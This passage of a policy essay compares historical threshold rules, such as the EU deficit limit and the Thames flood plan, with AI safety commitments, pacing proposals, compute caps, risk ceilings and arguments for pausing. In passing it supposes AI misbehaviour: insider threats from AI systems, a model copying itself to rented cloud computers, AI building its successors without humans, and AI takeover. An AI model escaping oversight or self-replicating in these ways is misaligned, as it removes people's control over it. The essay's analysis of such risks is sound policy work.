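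The 3 percent deficit limit is usually explained by a forecast of economic growth. The treaty also set a reference level of 60 percent of GDP for government debt. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation, a government with that much debt can borrow about 3 percent of GDP each year without its debt rising as a share of GDP (60 × 0.05 = 3). If growth is only 3 percent, the same deficit eventually pushes debt towards 100 percent of GDP. The limit contains no date, but whether it keeps debt at a safe level depends on a prediction about growth.

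By 2003, France and Germany had both exceeded the limit, and the European Commission recommended moving to the next stage of the procedure. In November, the member states' finance ministers put the procedure on hold instead. Germany had been the pact's strongest advocate in the 1990s, so this is a case of time inconsistency. A country couldn't vote on its own case at this stage, but France and Germany could vote on each other's.

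In July 2004, the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedure. But it accepted that the ministers could fail to reach the majority needed for the next step, so the ruling couldn't force them to act. In 2005, governments revised the pact to allow more exceptions and more time.

France and Germany had a reasonable economic argument. Both economies were weak, and cutting spending or raising taxes might have weakened them further. The ministers may also have been right that the rule was too rigid. But the people responsible for enforcing the rule were also the people it restricted, and they decided whether to apply it after they knew how it would affect them.

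Self-reporting also caused trouble, because even a precise threshold depends on accurate figures. In 2004, Greece revised its accounts and revealed that its deficit in 1999, the year used to judge whether it could join the euro, had been above the 3 percent limit.

Everyone knew what the limit was and when France and Germany had passed it. Better forecasts or more frequent tests wouldn't have helped. An AI company that sets its own triggers, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient has even more control over the outcome than the finance ministers had.

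### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

People who share a threshold may also disagree about where it lies. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), using an abstract game played for real money.

Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the total fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

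In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In another, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Groups that knew only the range contributed far too little and almost always suffered the loss.

The difference comes from what a single player gains by holding back one chip. Suppose each player contributes 15 chips, for a total of 150.

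| | Known threshold of 150 | Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Player saves | €1 | €1 |
| Increase in the chance of losing €15 | 100 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected cost to the player, including the lost €0.05 | €15.05 | €0.20 |

A player who trusts the others would be foolish to hold back when the threshold is known, but gains by holding back when it is uncertain. Each €1 that a player saves then costs the group €2, and the player bears only a tenth of that loss. If everyone reasons this way, contributions collapse.

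Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, so that players might lose anything from €10 to €20. This had little effect. Players could cooperate without knowing how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew what it would take to avoid it.

In a 2014 follow-up, groups often cooperated when the uncertainty about the threshold was small and rarely did when it was large. If the possible values span *R* chips, contributing one chip changes the risk by 1/*R*, so it is worthwhile if 15/*R* + 0.05 is more than 1. This is true when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, which suggests that the change in cooperation should come near that width. Better knowledge of a threshold may therefore do little good until it is precise enough, and then make a large difference.

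These results weaken the hope that a shared danger will make AI companies cooperate. The danger level for AI is also uncertain, so each company has a similar reason to go slightly further. Companies can remove some of the ambiguity by agreeing on a precise trigger, but that doesn't recreate the first version of the game, because a model that passes the agreed test score by one point won't cause an immediate catastrophe. A company can therefore still gain by ignoring the agreement unless someone penalises it.

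The comparison has weaknesses. The players were students with a few euros at stake, and no government enforced their pledges. The players' contributions were added together, whereas one company's unprotected model might cause a disaster however careful the others are. A company may also fear lawsuits or the loss of staff, which would give it a stronger reason to keep its commitments than the students had.

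### What the more successful rules had in common

The table compares the five kinds of rule on the points that mattered most.

| Rule | Did the signal come early enough? | Was the response fast enough? | Did the responsible people act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment thresholds | Yes | Yes | They reviewed policy, then replaced the rule |
| Pandemic bonds | No | No | Yes, because payment was automatic |
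| US bank capital | Often not | Often not | Yes on capital, but inconsistently on earlier signs |
| Thames Estuary plan | Yes, so far | Yes, so far | Yes, but the largest decision is still to come |
| EU deficit limit | Yes | Yes | No |

The central banks and the Thames planners had the best results. Both could measure the condition regularly and respond before it changed much. The central banks did this by responding quickly, while the Thames planners could take 20 years because the sea rises slowly. Both also expected to revise their plans, so a forecasting error led to a new decision instead of a crisis.

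The Bank of England and the Environment Agency also faced little pressure to ignore the signal. The Bank had committed only to a review when unemployment reached 7 percent, and bringing forward a flood defence deadline doesn't put the Agency behind a competitor. The EU had good data and plenty of time, but its rule failed as soon as it burdened two powerful members. Legal force helped in US banking, where regulators did apply the capital rule, but it couldn't make up for a late signal.

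Five cases are too few to generalize from, and well-documented rules may be unusual, because rules that quietly prevent a disaster are studied less than rules that fail in public. The older rules could also draw on decades of data on unemployment, bank capital and sea level, whereas most tests of dangerous AI capabilities are a few years old and measure a proxy for the danger.

AI also combines difficulties that most of these rules faced separately. Capabilities can grow as fast as the harm from an epidemic, some safeguards take years to build, as a flood barrier does, and the companies that must act are competing with one another. But AI developers have one advantage over the Thames planners, because they can stop training their own models while safeguards are unfinished, whereas the planners could not stop the sea from rising.

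## Designs that need different forecasts

Some proposals tie safeguards to triggers such as a forecast, a fixed schedule or a limit on the pace of research, rather than to a test result. Others would stop the most advanced AI development now. All of them require predictions, but often different ones from those an if-then commitment requires.

### Triggers that include a forecast

A forecast could trigger the safeguards in OpenAI's first framework. Its promise to harden security and its rules on releasing models and developing them further applied once a model reached a given level or was "forecasted to reach" it. OpenAI's reason was that many safeguards take time to put in place. Its preparedness team would study trends in dangerous capabilities and send the company's leaders and board a monthly report with any early warnings.

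A forecast can prompt work on a safeguard long before a test would. But OpenAI didn't say how likely the danger had to be, or how far ahead the forecast should look. Suppose a safeguard takes 20 months to build, and a forecaster thinks the danger has the same chance of arriving each month. If the company waits for a 50 percent chance of arrival within 20 months, it will start only when the forecaster's median date is 20 months away. If 10 percent is enough, it will start when the median is still 11 years away.

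Recent forecasts show the risk of waiting until a the estimated probability reaches 50 percent. The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly forecasts AI progress, changed its dates sharply during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, the same three forecasters had barely changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo then gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, after what Lifland and colleagues called a very unexpected acceleration, the whole team thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027.

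A company that used Kokotajlo's forecasts with a 50 percent trigger would have waited in August and started building in November. The safeguard takes 20 months to build, so it would have been ready in July 2028, after the predicted arrival. With a 10 percent trigger, the company would already have been building in August.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI too, as experts did when they predicted how much it would help novices in the wet-lab trial. A low-probability trigger guards against late forecasts but causes more false alarms. It also brings back the dispute about timelines, because the company would have to choose whose forecast to use. Someone whose median date is 2050 would put the chance of arrival within 20 months at about 5 percent, so they would say that even the 10 percent trigger hadn't fired.

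OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, requires safeguards for models that reach a given capability level, although forecasts can still bring a model under the framework during development. When OpenAI prepared early for High cyber capability, it only had to think that its next model *could* reach that level, which is how a low-probability trigger should work.

### Targets that apply whatever the tests show

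When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it added targets that don't depend on a trigger. It now has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, whether human or AI. It also plans to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases.

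Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its progress. Work can begin before any test shows a danger, which helps with safeguards that take a long time to prepare. Staff also have less reason to argue that a model lacks a capability, because the goals apply whether or not the model has it.

But a roadmap doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If Anthropic planned to meet its goals in a year and its models became dangerous in six months, it could keep every promise in the roadmap and still release a model without adequate protection. To choose the goals, the company has to predict which safeguards will be useful and how much its staff can finish in time.

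Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, are meant to expose such gaps. They describe how the models' capabilities, the main threats and the existing safeguards relate to one another, and estimate the overall risk. They cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, and must address any difference between what the company does and what it recommends for the whole industry. An earlier report on the ASL-3 safeguards seems to have had some effect. Karnofsky says when staff considered changing the filters, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

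The reports can't replace forecasts of growth. At forecaster C's rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports, so a reader who learns that the risk was low in March still has to judge whether it will be low in August.

### Rules that slow the pace of development

In 2026 many people in the AI industry began to call for "pacing" AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability arrive in a country. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as speeding up when security and institutions can cope and slowing down when they can't, but complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice.

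In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work.

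Anthropic delayed because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection for their weights than it could provide in November. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had published no trigger for the pause, so outsiders can't predict when it would pause again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

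Anthropic's other new measure is closer to a rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on improving future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He wants to prevent a loop in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

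A waiting period adjusts to the pace of progress without a forecast. If a company trains a better model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps its newest model out of research about 15 percent of the time. If it trains one every month, the figure rises to almost half. But someone has to decide which models count as advances, and a company could avoid some of the waiting by calling an improvement minor.

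Two analyses estimate how much these measures would delay more powerful AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers both of Anthropic's measures and the proposed law. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers the waiting periods. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay estimated by Lifland | Delay estimated by Gould and Bostock |
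|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months | 126 days until superintelligence |

The delays are short because research continues during a waiting period. Gould and Bostock explain that a company can still use its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses are not independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

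The six-week delay may set Anthropic back much more than 2–3 days in the race with other companies. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The estimate also leaves out the benefit of six more weeks for Anthropic to improve its security before the new weights exist.

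A stricter proposal would limit the computing power that companies can use to improve their models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors to check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would require reliable accounting instead of a test for dangerous capabilities, though auditors would sometimes struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough, and that governments should use the time to adopt a more lasting policy.

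### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Whether a year is enough depends on how much safety researchers can achieve in that time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem, in which a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator promises both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, to about 1 percent a month. The deadline ensures that AI reaches each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival can't catch up.

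The main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. This takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. Without protection, the most capable model would create about 57 times the risk ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Gan's central assumption is that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of about 17 months.

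If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take about 34 months, and the regulator could keep the risk below the ceiling or meet the deadline, but not both. Even the best possible plan would need safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes to do both. Nobody has measured its productivity in this way, so the regulator would have to make both promises without knowing whether it could keep them both.

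Gan also describes a plan that comes close to this minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models along the path it would have followed at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts development a year late, it needs only an eighth of that power to follow the path, instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

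These results come from an invented scenario and don't estimate the real danger. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Independent assessors would also have to judge the monthly chance of catastrophe, which is harder to measure than a model's capability. The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, since a company that stayed at 1 percent a month for 30 months would create a 26 percent chance of catastrophe.

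In the model, a risk ceiling fixes the level of danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, as does a promise to pause until safeguards are ready. If a rule instead fixes how a company divides its computing power, the delay is predictable but the danger can vary. Slowing down can increase the total risk if nobody uses the time for safety research, because people spend longer exposed to models that are already dangerous.

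*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how a similar tradeoff might look to people who disagree about the danger. It considers a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent for someone who initially puts it at 75 percent, and to 14 percent for someone who initially puts it at 25 percent. The second person therefore sees less than half the benefit for the same loss to customers.

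### Preparing governments for many kinds of crisis

Governments can also prepare for the possibility that developers' safeguards fail. Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing responses that would help in many different crises, instead of asking which crisis is most likely. For example, officials can plan for an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. They can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers officials would need to shut it down, without estimating when or whether this will happen.

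The method starts with a varied collection of scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Some involve deliberate attacks and others involve accidents. Variety matters because planners can easily concentrate on a familiar threat. In the 2000s, US officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios, and 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of responses they prepared.

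For each scenario, Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a response would be relevant, whether a government could improvise it, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and how much it might harm others. A government can use the ratings to look for responses that help in most scenarios or matter most in the worst ones.

In a small trial, researchers rated 13 of 65 possible responses and judged that a government could improvise only one of them. Most ways of ranking the responses favoured the same two: mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a fuller study confirmed these results, governments could begin preparing before they agreed on how likely each crisis was. One easy step would be to decide in advance which institution leads the response to each type of crisis.

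The results are preliminary, because no response had more than two ratings and the team did the rating itself. The ratings are also partly forecasts, since nobody has tried most of these responses in an AI crisis. A government that gives likely scenarios more weight has to predict which ones are likely, while if it weights them equally, the choice of scenarios determines the answer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should pay for expensive preparations.

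### Stopping without a trigger

Some critics think nobody can rely on a trigger to come early enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge should stop, not just slow down. He likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

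Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a driver who knows where the cliff is but plans to brake only when close to it. The brakes may work less well than the driver expects, so stopping may take longer than planned. Häggström's driver, by contrast, doesn't know the danger level.

Westover criticises a plan that would let a company deploy a model only if it convinced outside auditors that the model was safe. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous development might continue with official approval. A rule-out standard has a similar weakness if the people applying it can't say what evidence would be enough.

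Proposals to stop differ in scope. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe AI applications.

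Some supporters of a pause rely on short timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Others emphasise the stakes. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

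Suppose stopping would lose 20 units of value by delaying benefits, and would prevent 100 units of harm if dangerous AI was about to arrive. Stopping would be worthwhile if the danger was more than 20 percent likely. The sceptic B, who puts it at 5 percent, would object to the loss because the danger probably won't occur. If the harm was 10,000 units instead, stopping would be worthwhile above 0.2 percent, and B should support it without changing their timeline. Grace's argument therefore requires agreement about how much is at stake, but little agreement about dates.

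Opponents think a pause could also do great harm. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to scare off investors and cause a long decline in AI development. Wolajacy thinks humanity might then never get superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace thinks people are unlikely to abandon such a valuable technology for an extremely long time. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

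Anyone who stops AI development also has to decide when to resume it. Lifland wants to wait until people know with high confidence how to build powerful AI safely, while Scher and colleagues would wait until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Someone has to define and test these conditions. Lifland would also give up on the pause if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Stopping therefore needs no forecast of when AI will become dangerous, but it relies on forecasts about safety research and rivals.

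### How the costs and failures compare

| Design | Main forecast that remains | Cost if dangerous AI is far off | How it could fail if dangerous AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-based trigger | When the capability will arrive | Safeguards built years too early | The forecast changes too late to finish the safeguard |
| Roadmap and risk reports | Which safeguards will be useful and achievable | Mostly staff time and money | The company meets its goals but still releases a dangerous model |
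| Waiting period or cap on research computing | How much safety the extra time will buy | Slower progress for everyone covered | The delay is too short |
| Risk ceiling with a deadline | How productive safety research will be, and the monthly chance of catastrophe | Up to 13 percent of five years' AI services for the plan in Gan's scenario | The regulator has to break one of the two promises |
| Preparing government responses | Which scenarios matter and which responses would work | Low for planning, higher for specialised staff and equipment | Governments aren't ready, or the harm is irreversible |
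| Stopping now | Whether rivals will stop, and when it will be safe to resume | New benefits delayed for as long as the stop lasts, or possibly lost | Rivals continue, or development resumes too soon |

B could accept a roadmap or basic government planning without giving up much, but neither would reliably stop a dangerous model. Measures such as a long waiting period or a halt would do more for A, but they would burden B before there is any sign of danger.

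Developers and governments can combine these designs. A company could use a low-probability forecast to start work on secure buildings and chips, and a test result to decide when to turn on its filters. A short waiting period can also prepare people for a longer one. Lifland considers 14 days far too short, but thinks the experiment is useful practice for companies that may later have to keep a new model out of their research for months.
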